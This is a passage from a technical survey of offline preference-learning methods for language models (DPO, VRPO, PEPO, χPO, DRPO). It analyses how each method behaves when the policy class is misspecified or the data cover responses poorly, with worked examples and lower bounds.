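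The experiments don't settle what happens when the policy class is wrong. In the synthetic experiment, the true reward is built from a policy in the class, so realizability holds exactly while the link varies. DPO gets worse as the link departs from the logistic curve, and OSPO holds up best. A second experiment trains a small correction to Qwen3-0.6B on preferences simulated from a reward model's scores. Realizability is doubtful there, but nobody measured it, and according to the paper, the result should be read only qualitatively because the experiment was repeated just four times.

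### Less noise around the same limit

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) allow the most kinds of misspecification. Preferences may be intransitive, the link function may be wrong, and the true reward may lie outside the class. They state that for DPO-style training, correct specification would require the true reward to be the implicit reward of some policy. Their main results do not assume this.

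Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), first trains a larger auxiliary model of preferences. It then trains the policy on a loss with three parts:

- the ordinary loss on the human labels,
- minus the loss on the same pairs with labels from the auxiliary model,
- plus the loss on fresh pairs from the reference policy, again with the auxiliary model's labels.

If the reference policy is known, the last two parts have the same average, so they cancel on average. They remove noise from the draw of pairs. In a misspecified class, different pairs move θ in different directions, as when A–C comparisons raise it and comparisons with B lower it, so the fitted θ depends on how many of each the sample contains. The fresh pairs average this out. If the class is correct, no pair moves θ away from its right value on average over the pair's labels, so the method gains nothing asymptotically.

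Let θ̄ be the parameter with the lowest expected loss in the class. For both VRPO and the ordinary method, the theorem says that the expected gap to the optimal policy is

gap(θ̄) + trace( V · (−∇²J(θ̄)) ) + a term of order n^(−3/2),

where V is the covariance matrix of the fitted parameters. VRPO has the smaller V, up to higher-order terms that include the error of the auxiliary model. The first term is the same for both methods, as Ye and colleagues point out, and it does not shrink with more data. So if the best-fitting policy is worse than the reference policy, VRPO converges to that worse policy with less scatter. The theorem gives no bound on gap(θ̄) in terms of the approximation error or coverage, and the method involves no pessimism.

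Ye and colleagues conclude that lower variance directly means a smaller gap. This requires the average reward to curve downwards around θ̄, as it does at a maximum, but under misspecification θ̄ need not be a maximum of the average reward. Take the example in which A, B and C are worth 1, 6 and 0 and the reference policy itself supplies the pairs. DPO's limit at β = 1 is θ̄ = 0.197, and the second derivative of J there is about +0.39. If the estimates fell evenly at 0.2 above and 0.2 below this value, the average reward would be 0.761, while landing on θ̄ every time gives 0.754. Some of the noisy runs end up closer to the reference policy, and they gain more than the others lose. The difference is tiny, but its sign is the opposite of the one the method is meant to deliver. (J also has a slope at θ̄, so a bias of order 1/n in the estimate matters as much as the variance does.)

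VRPO still beat DPO by a large margin on Anthropic's dialogue data. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's answers in 78 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the sampling temperature. The improvement on the TL;DR summaries was modest, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a poorly matched reference model. VRPO used a hinge loss in the dialogue runs, but this alone does not explain its advantage there, because DPO with a hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO. Two methods with the same limit can differ this much only if at least one is still far from it, so the experiment is informative about training with limited data but provides little evidence about the limit.

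### An ensemble for data of unknown origin

χPO assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses. Developers often train on responses from other companies' models, whose probabilities they can't compute. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method called PEPO that gets its pessimism from disagreement between models and never needs those probabilities.

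PEPO splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains one DPO-style policy π̃_ℓ on each, with a small shift in the sigmoid that makes the estimated rewards more cautious. It then answers a prompt from the policy

π_out(y | x) ∝ min over ℓ of π̃_ℓ(y | x)·e^(−ζ_ℓ(x)).

The factor with ζ_ℓ puts the members on a common scale for each prompt, using their average log-ratios on the other subsets' responses. A response gets a high probability only if it has a high probability under every member. The algorithm samples exactly from π_out by drawing a response from one member and accepting it with a probability that depends on how much the other members agree. The large experiments use a faster version that takes the minimum across members at each token.

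The theorem is for the tabular setting, in which the numbers of prompts and responses, |X| and |A|, are finite and the policy class contains every policy, apart from a cap on the size of implicit rewards. It therefore satisfies realizability automatically. Let C* be the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy with the unknown data policy in the denominator. Then for any β, with high probability and up to logarithms and powers of R_max, the gap in the regularized objective is at most

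√( C*·e^(R_max)·|X|·|A|² / n ).

A second bound, which shrinks like 1/(βn), is better when β is large. Neither bound depends on the coverage of π_out, and the user doesn't need to know C* or the data policy.

The proof depends on a pessimistic event: for every prompt and response, the ensemble's estimate of how much better the response is than an average response in the data is at or below the truth. When the event holds, overrating π_out's responses cannot add to the gap, so only errors on the comparison policy's responses remain. Barla and colleagues show that the event is likely by considering one pair of responses at a time. If a beat b in 7 of 10 comparisons, the cautious estimate of its win rate is 7/12. The chance that all L members' estimates are at or above the true win rate is at most e^(−2L/7), so with enough members, at least one estimate is likely to be below the true rate, and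 the minimum is then below it too.

This requires the number of members, L, to be at least 3.5·log(|X|·|A|²/δ). For a single prompt with 10^94 possible responses, that is about 1,500 members, and the bound also contains a factor of 10^188. The experiments use two to four members. With three, the lemma guarantees only a 58 percent probability of a low estimate for any one pair.

The argument also assumes that a policy in the class can match the observed frequency of each pair separately. A policy over three responses has only two free numbers with which to match three pairs. Its log-odds for those pairs must sum to zero when taken in a cycle, and the log-odds of noisy observed frequencies rarely do. The step therefore seems to need a further argument even when the class contains every policy. In a restricted class, the step fails because fitting one pair changes the prediction for others.

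### An error that every member shares

Splitting the data makes the members' sampling errors independent, but they still share systematic errors because all of them are fitted within the same policy class to data from the same source. As the subsets grow, every member converges to the same best-fitting policy, so the minimum of their estimates converges to the estimate any one of them would give.

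The ensemble fails on the same policy class as the max-min version of RPO. That class can only assign the rewards θ, 0 and 2θ to A, B and C. As before, only A has a nonzero true reward, and the data policy and the reference policy both produce C with probability one in a million. Suppose three ensemble members are each trained on a third of a million comparisons. The A–B pairs give each member an estimate of θ ≈ ½, with a standard error of about 0.005, and so an estimated reward of about 1 for C. These estimates for C are all too high by about 1 but differ by only around 0.01, so taking the minimum barely reduces the error.

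The pessimistic event now fails for C, and more data brings the members' estimates closer together around the wrong value. If β is below about 0.038, every member ranks C above A, and so does the ensemble. At β = 0.02 the ensemble answers C almost every time, and the average reward falls from ¼ to nearly 0. The sampler accepts nearly everything because the members agree. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model might one day use disagreement to decide when to answer "I do not know". Disagreement would give no such signal here, even though C appears at most once in most members' data. If C had a separate parameter, members with so little evidence would tend to differ about it.

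A chi-squared penalty would keep the policy away from C, as it did in the comparison with RPO. But it requires the probabilities of a policy that covers the data, which PEPO was designed to avoid needing. In practice, the ensemble members are also very similar, because they share one frozen language model and differ only in small low-rank corrections. This saves memory but makes them more likely to make the same errors.

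PEPO still did well in the reported tests. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a mix of models, and used a Llama-3-70B judge to compare PEPO's answers with those of the starting model.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

These are win rates in percent at each method's best epoch, from one random seed. DPO's win rate rises for the first few epochs and then drops, while PEPO's levels off once L is large enough. The runs used β = 0.1, and at that value the ensemble in the example above would almost never answer C, so good results there don't rule out a large shared error. In their conclusion, Barla and colleagues leave open how to extend the guarantee to general policy classes when the data policy is unknown, and how to remove the assumption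 that the class contains the optimum.

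## Can any offline method compete with the best policy in the class without realizability?

An offline method can come close to the best policy in any finite class if "best" means the highest win rate against the reference policy. This is true whatever the class contains and whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. If "best" means the highest average reward, learning from single comparisons leaves a gap that may remain even with more data, though it is small when rewards have a narrow range. Both results depend on coverage, which worsens quickly as responses get longer.

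### Estimating a win rate without a model

Let W(π) be the probability that a response from π beats an independent response from the reference policy. For a single prompt, W(π) is the sum over responses of π(y)·q(y), where q(y) is the chance that y beats a reference response. It is therefore linear in the policy's probabilities, and the comparisons reveal q directly. With two draws from the reference policy per comparison, y turns up as the winner with probability 2·π_ref(y)·q(y). Averaging π/π_ref over the winning responses thus gives 2W(π), so

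W(π) = ½ · average of π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w).

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) state this identity in a slightly different form in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. The identity requires the sampling probabilities π_ref but no reward function, and it holds even if preferences are intransitive. Statisticians call the ratio π/π_ref an importance weight.

The sample average of these weights is an unbiased estimate of each policy's win rate, but picking the policy with the highest estimate is a bad idea. Suppose the reference policy produces response B with probability 0.01, and B happens to win one of 20 comparisons. The policy that always answers B then has an estimated win rate of 100/40, or 250 percent.

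### Pessimism without a reward model

The same difficulty arises when researchers learn a treatment rule from past medical decisions. They know how likely each patient was to get each treatment, but they see only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, subtract a penalty R(π) from each policy's estimated value and pick the policy with the highest result. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error for every policy in the class, the chosen policy's true value is at most 2R(π*) below that of any policy π* in the class. This holds because the chosen policy's true value is at least its penalized score, which is at least the penalized score of π*, and that score is at most 2R(π*) below the true value of π*.

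Jin and colleagues do not assume that the policy class contains an optimal policy, or make any assumption about how outcomes depend on patients and treatments. For deterministic policies, they prove that the gap to the best policy in the class is of order 1/√n as long as the data include that policy's choices often enough, even if other policies in the class are very poorly covered.

*Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, 2023) simplifies the method by treating overestimates and underestimates separately. Importance-weighted rewards are never negative, so their extreme values are all high. The paper adds a small constant γ to the sampling probability in each denominator, which shrinks the large values and makes every estimate slightly pessimistic. The method can then choose the policy with the highest estimate without adding a further penalty.

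Their correction does not transfer directly to language models. They set γ in proportion to 1/√n, and adding even 0.001 to a response probability of 2^(−100) makes the weight nearly zero. Their coverage measure also sums π/π_ref over all possible actions, so for the reference policy itself it equals the number of actions, which is enormous for text. The remedy is to shrink the ratio instead of adding γ to the probability. The following bound adapts their argument to comparisons and is not a theorem from either paper.

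Write u for half the winner's ratio, so that the average of u is W(π), and estimate the win rate by

Ŵ(π) = average over the data of log(1 + λu)/λ.

This is close to u when u is small and grows only logarithmically when u is large. Let L now be log(2|Π|/δ). The expected value of exp(log(1 + λu)) is 1 + λW(π), which is at most e^(λW(π)). By Markov's inequality and a union bound over the class, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, no estimate exceeds the true win rate by more than L/(λn).

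For underestimates, the same argument with the inequality 1/(1 + λu) ≤ 1 − λu + λ²u² shows that Ŵ(π) is below W(π) by at most λ times the average of u², plus L/(λn). Since a response y wins with probability at most 2·π_ref(y), the average of u² is at most C^π/2.

Now give each policy its own λ = 2√(L/(n·C^π)), and choose the policy with the highest value of

Ŵ(π) − ½·√(C^π·L/n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy π̂ satisfies, for every π* in Π,

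W(π*) − W(π̂) ≤ 2·√(C^π*·L/n).

This is an agnostic, single-policy guarantee with neither V_max nor an exponential factor. If the coverage coefficients are unknown, using a single λ = 2√(L/n) without the penalty gives the weaker bound (C^π* + 1)·√(L/n).

In the example with the lucky response B, suppose the only other policy is the reference policy and δ is 0.2. Always answering B now scores −0.91 and the reference policy scores 0.23, so the method selects the reference policy. The bound is 0.042 in the numerical example used for χPO and RPO, where the comparison policy has coefficient 2. For scale, a policy that writes only the better half of the reference policy's responses has coefficient 2 and wins up to 75 percent of the time.

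The difference from DPO is clearest in the example where A, B and C are worth 1, 6 and 0 and the reference policy rarely writes B. With unlimited data, DPO ends with a win rate of 0.504, while always answering B has a win rate of 0.97 and a coefficient of 20. If the class is a grid of 1,000 values of θ that includes very negative ones, and δ is 0.05, about 85,000 comparisons are enough for the importance-weighted estimate to guarantee a win rate of at least 0.87. Any policy in this class with a win rate that high answers B at least 83 percent of the time and has an average reward of about 5 or more. The importance-weighted estimate avoids DPO's error because it scores each policy separately.

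### Average reward and the bent logistic curve

Average reward is also linear in the policy, so the difficulty comes from the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference between two responses is the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the win rate. If we assign the number a to a win and b to a loss, the expected value is p·a + (1 − p)·b, which is linear in p, while the log-odds are not. So no function of a single label is an unbiased estimate of the reward difference.

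Two hypothetical worlds show that even a cleverer method cannot always avoid this. Each prompt has two responses, which the reference policy writes equally often, and the policy class contains only "always first" and "always second". In one world, the first response is better by 1 on 66.2 percent of prompts and worse by 3 on the rest. On a new prompt, the first response is preferred exactly half the time, but its average reward is 0.35 lower. In the other world, the responses swap roles. If no prompt occurs twice and nothing in a prompt reveals which of the two groups it belongs to, both worlds produce data with the same distribution. Any learner's policy therefore falls at least 0.17 short of the better policy's average reward in one of the worlds. For any number of comparisons, there is a problem of this kind with enough distinct prompts to cause this shortfall.

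Still, the log-odds curve is nearly straight in the middle. If a line approximates the reward difference by a·(p − ½), with an error of at most m on every pair, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ a·[ W(π*) − W(π̂) ] + 2m.

The table gives the line with the smallest maximum error.

| Reward range R_max | Multiplier a | Largest error m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 1.06 |

For a reward range of 1, the numerical example gives a bound on average reward of about 0.22 without assuming realizability. The explicit bound for RPO was 0.37 and assumed that the class contained the true reward. For a range of 5, the extra term alone is 2.1. Most of this loss is of a kind that can't be avoided, though it might be smaller, because the least favourable pair of worlds forces a shortfall of m/2.

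The term 2m does not depend on coverage or on how well the class fits the reward, unlike the floor in the misspecified χPO bound. More informative labels would reduce 2m. With several independent judgments of the same pair, a learner can estimate a polynomial in p, which approximates the log-odds more closely than a line does. If annotators give unbiased numerical ratings, importance weighting estimates average reward directly, as in the setting of Jin and colleagues.

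### The cost of long responses

A response's importance weight is a product of one ratio per token. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that such products can give estimates very high variance. Dividing the weights by their sum reduces the variance but introduces bias.

Suppose that at every token the reference policy chooses between two options with equal probability, and the comparison policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The coverage coefficient is 1.04 for one token and 1.04^T for T tokens. With the same class and δ as in the numerical example, this is the number of comparisons needed to bring the win-rate bound down to 0.1.

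| Tokens | Coverage coefficient | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 420,000 |
| 200 | 2,550 | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 10^17 | 10^21 |

At 1,000 tokens, the average weight is one, but the typical weight is about one in a billion. Nearly every comparison has a negligible effect on the estimate, which depends on rare responses that the sample almost certainly lacks. Clipping the weights would prevent extreme estimates, but it would also remove most of the quantity being estimated.

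The χPO bound contains the same coefficient, so its theorem has the same problem. But DPO trains on the logarithm of the ratio, which is about −20 for a typical response here, so it can learn from every comparison. This requires assuming that one reward function explains all the comparisons, which makes DPO vulnerable to misspecification. Importance weighting avoids that assumption, but it has to estimate the value of whole responses.

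Li shows how general this data requirement is. In a task with H steps and A possible actions at each, a learner can act at random and use importance weights to find a policy within ε of the best in any finite class Π, without realizability. It needs on the order of A^H·log|Π|/ε² episodes, because a policy that takes one fixed action at each step has coverage coefficient A^H against random actions. By a classical no-free-lunch result, for some policy classes every learner needs at least on the order of min(A^H, |Π|, N)/ε² episodes, where N is the number of state-action pairs.

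Good coverage of individual steps is not always enough to avoid the exponential dependence. Li proves that agnostic learning can be intractable even for a learner that can restart episodes from a distribution covering the possible states well at each step, which an offline learner cannot do. But in Li's hard cases the learner does not know how actions change the state, while a language model's state is just the text so far, so the results do not establish whether agnostic learning is intractable for text. Realizability also matters greatly when the learner can query an expert for the value of an action. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with log|Π|, A and H if the expert's policy belongs to the class, but otherwise it can grow in proportion to a measure of the class's complexity that may be exponential in H.

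### Two chances to get the win rate right

Importance weighting fails if the sampling probabilities are wrong. A developer could instead train a preference model ĝ, which predicts the chance that one response beats another, and average its predictions over responses from π. This avoids importance weights but fails if ĝ is wrong. Xu and colleagues combine the two. Their estimate starts with the predicted win rate and adds a correction, the average over the data of

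½ · [ π(y₁)/π̂_ref(y₁) − π(y₂)/π̂_ref(y₂) ] · ( Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂) ),

where Z is 1 if y₁ won and 0 otherwise, and π̂_ref is the estimated sampling policy. If ĝ is right, the last factor averages to zero for every pair, so errors in π̂_ref do no harm. If π̂_ref is right, the correction removes the error in ĝ. The estimate is "doubly robust" because only one of the two needs to be correct. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is at most of the order of the product of their errors, so two errors of 0.1 contribute about 0.01.

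A good preference model also reduces the variance. When ĝ and π̂_ref are both correct, the variance of the correction for one comparison is at most (C^π − 1)/8, compared with a bound of C^π/2 for importance weighting alone. But even a perfect model cannot predict which response a noisy annotator will choose, and the weights multiply that noise, so the variance still depends on coverage.

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews written by a 125-million-parameter model. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, and simulation gave the true win rate, 0.681. They corrupted ĝ by replacing it with random numbers, and π̂_ref by using the model from before fine-tuning. When at least one was intact, the error became small at moderate sample sizes. When both were corrupted, it stayed much larger and hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons.

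Their training method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), maximizes the estimated win rate minus β times a KL penalty. Its main theorem bounds the gap in win rate to the best policy in the class by order

β + √(v/n) + v/n + (error of π̂_ref)·(error of ĝ),

where v measures the complexity of the class. It assumes neither the Bradley-Terry model nor realizability, so it is an agnostic guarantee. However, it requires one bound on π/π_ref for every policy in the class, which makes it an all-policy guarantee, and the method is not pessimistic. The two ideas are compatible, since Jin and colleagues already apply their penalty to a doubly robust estimate of outcomes.

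For average reward under the Bradley-Terry model, Xu and colleagues reintroduce realizability by assuming that the class contains π*, the policy with the highest unpenalized reward (not π_β). Because π* gives a best response to every prompt, any reward π̂ loses relative to π* also lowers its win rate against π*, and the slope of the logistic curve limits the ratio of the reward loss to the win-rate loss. A win-rate gap then bounds the reward gap up to a factor of 5.1 for a reward range of 1, and 150 for a range of 5. If the best policy in the class instead does better than π̂ on some prompts and worse on others, gains and losses in win rate can cancel while those in reward do not, as happened in the two imagined worlds.

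In tests with GPT-4o-mini as judge, DRPO beat DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, by clear margins on TL;DR summaries. On Anthropic's dialogue data, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model won 57 percent of comparisons against PPO with the same reward model and roughly tied with DPO. Xu and colleagues clip the weights in training but say that high variance may remain a problem when the trained policy moves far from the reference policy. They did not vary the policy class, so we can't tell from these tests how much of the gain comes from dropping realizability.

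### What no learner can avoid

A guarantee against the best policy in the class does not extend to better policies outside it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove a limit in *Pointwise or Pairwise* for the harder goal of competing with the best policy of all. Their learner is given N responses with noisy numerical scores and a finite class F of candidate reward functions, none of which has to be correct. Let ε be the average squared error of the best candidate on responses from the reference policy.

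In the construction, every prompt has two responses, and the reference policy generates the second with probability 1/C. The prompts form two groups. In one group, the candidates in F cover every possible pattern of preferences, and the learner has to find the right one from noisy scores. In the other, all candidates rate the two responses equally, but one response is actually better by √(2Cε), and a hidden coin toss for each prompt decides which. The number of prompts in this group grows in proportion to Nε, so the learner never sees enough scores on one prompt to work out which response is better.

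For every learner, there is then a true reward for which the expected shortfall is at least

(1/48) · [ √(Cε) + R_max·√(C·log₂|F|/N) ].

The learner may return any policy, including one that no candidate in F induces. It may even have access to the whole construction except the coin tosses.

Lee and colleagues compare this lower bound with an upper bound for a pessimistic method that fits the scores by least squares and penalizes poorly covered policies. When there are only a few responses per prompt, the two bounds depend on C, ε and N in the same way, but their constants are far apart. For R_max = 1, C = 4 and ε = 0.0025 (a root-mean-square error of 0.05), the upper bound levels off at 0.24. The stated lower bound on the loss is only 0.002, though a step in its proof gives 0.018. The method also requires π_ref and an upper limit on ε to set its penalty, much as χPO requires an estimate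 of its reward error to set β.

The theorem covers reward learning from numerical scores, not comparisons or policy classes, but its coin-toss argument carries over. A comparison provides information about a toss only if it includes both responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a preference with reward gap g then changes the label's distribution by a KL divergence of at most g²/2. With at least 2nε prompts in the second group, the rest of the proof gives an expected shortfall of at least √(2Cε)/8, or about 0.18·√(Cε). Lee and colleagues do not state this extension, which is a reading of their proof. It also applies to direct methods because the argument allows any learner. The floor in the misspecified χPO bound has the same form, √C times a root-mean-square error, so no offline method can remove it from a guarantee that covers comparison policies outside the class.

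This is consistent with the win-rate guarantee, which has no approximation term, because the comparison policies differ. Suppose the class in the lower-bound problem contains 2^d policies that differ only on the d prompts of the first group. Importance weighting competes with the best of these at a rate of √(C·d/n), and the hidden tosses do not matter because no policy in the class follows them. If the class also includes every pattern of choices on the second group, the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to nε. The error from misspecification then appears as error from searching a larger class, since √(C·log|Π|/n) levels off at order √(Cε).

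### Average and uniform error

The factor √C appears because ε is an average under the reference policy, so errors on rare responses barely affect it. If some candidate reward is instead within ε_∞ of the true reward on every response, then, as in the analysis of RPO, the bound does not depend on coverage. The best policy under that candidate is at most 2ε_∞ worse than the best policy in the class.

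The learner still has to find that candidate, and ordinary regression may not find it. Suppose the reference policy generates A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, and their true rewards are 0.5 and 0.

| Candidate | Reward of A | Reward of B | Average squared error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.1 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0081 | 0.9 |

With unlimited data, least squares picks f₂, which recommends the worthless response B, even though f₁ is within 0.1 of the truth everywhere and recommends A. Because the sampling policy differs from the final policy, an avoidable error of 0.1 becomes one of 0.9.

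Lee and colleagues report that Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy proved in 2024 that ordinary regression can amplify uniform error in this way, and that they introduced a "disagreement-based" regression that avoids it. In the example, the candidates differ by 0.1 on A and by 0.8 on B. Comparing them only on B, where they clearly disagree, would favor f₁.

This does not contradict the lower bound. In the coin-toss construction, the best candidate is wrong by √(2Cε) on the second response to every prompt in the second group, so ε_∞ is √(2Cε). For C = 4 and a root-mean-square error of 0.05, ε_∞ is 0.14. The unavoidable loss is of order ε_∞, with no further factor for coverage. Whether the error looks amplified therefore depends on how we measure the misspecification.

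A direct method can have a small uniform error only if some policy in the class has nearly correct implicit reward differences, even on pairs that the reference policy almost never generates. Comparisons drawn from the reference policy can't be used to check this condition, because they contain almost no information about those pairs.
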